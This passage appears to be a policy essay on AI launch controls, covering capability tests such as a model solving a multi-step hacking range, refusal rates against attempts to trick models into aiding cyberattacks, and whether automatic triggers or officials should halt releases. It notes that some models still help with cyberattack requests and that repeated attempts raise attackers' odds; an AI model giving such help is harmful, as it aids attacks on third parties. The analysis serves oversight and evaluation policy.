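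A model's measured ability can also grow after the first test. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, twice the original score, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A cut-off of five completions would have flagged the later version but not the first, although both had the same name. OpenAI's framework treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use the model.

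Finally, a capability rating doesn't account for the safeguards on the model that customers use. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Despite this large improvement, an attacker who could make eight independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51 percent), unless OpenAI's monitoring caught them first.

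### Automatic triggers or official discretion

With so many sources of error, letting a test score alone stop a launch would be risky. A fixed trigger also becomes outdated quickly. If a government had set one in April based on completing The Last Ones, it would have been a poor way to tell the strongest models apart by December. And if a company's own rating can halt its work, the company has a reason to test less or rate its models lower. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a rating that was bound to cause it trouble.

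Discretion did not work well either. In June the US government took two Anthropic models away from every customer over reported jailbreaks. In September it took no public action against a model that OpenAI rated Critical. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as stronger safeguards or a favourable secret review. But without a published rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the government, which was in a legal dispute with one of the companies, treated them alike. Anthropic, which had already proposed a government veto, wanted it to be part of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

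It is probably best to make the cheap steps automatic and leave the expensive ones to an official. In the example above, suppose that an outside retest cost $5 million and saved $100 million whenever the model was dangerous. The retest would be worthwhile if the probability of danger were above 5 percent, so four successes in ten would justify a retest, but not a month's delay. Notifying the government and warning defenders cost even less, so weaker evidence could justify them.

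Before ordering a developer to stop a launch, an official should consider more than the model's score, including how good the safeguards are and whether rival models already have the same capabilities. The official should have to decide by a deadline and publish as many of the reasons as security allows, and the developer should be able to appeal. Under such a rule, OpenAI's announcement on 7 August would have started an outside test at once, and someone other than OpenAI would have had to decide before 3 September whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.
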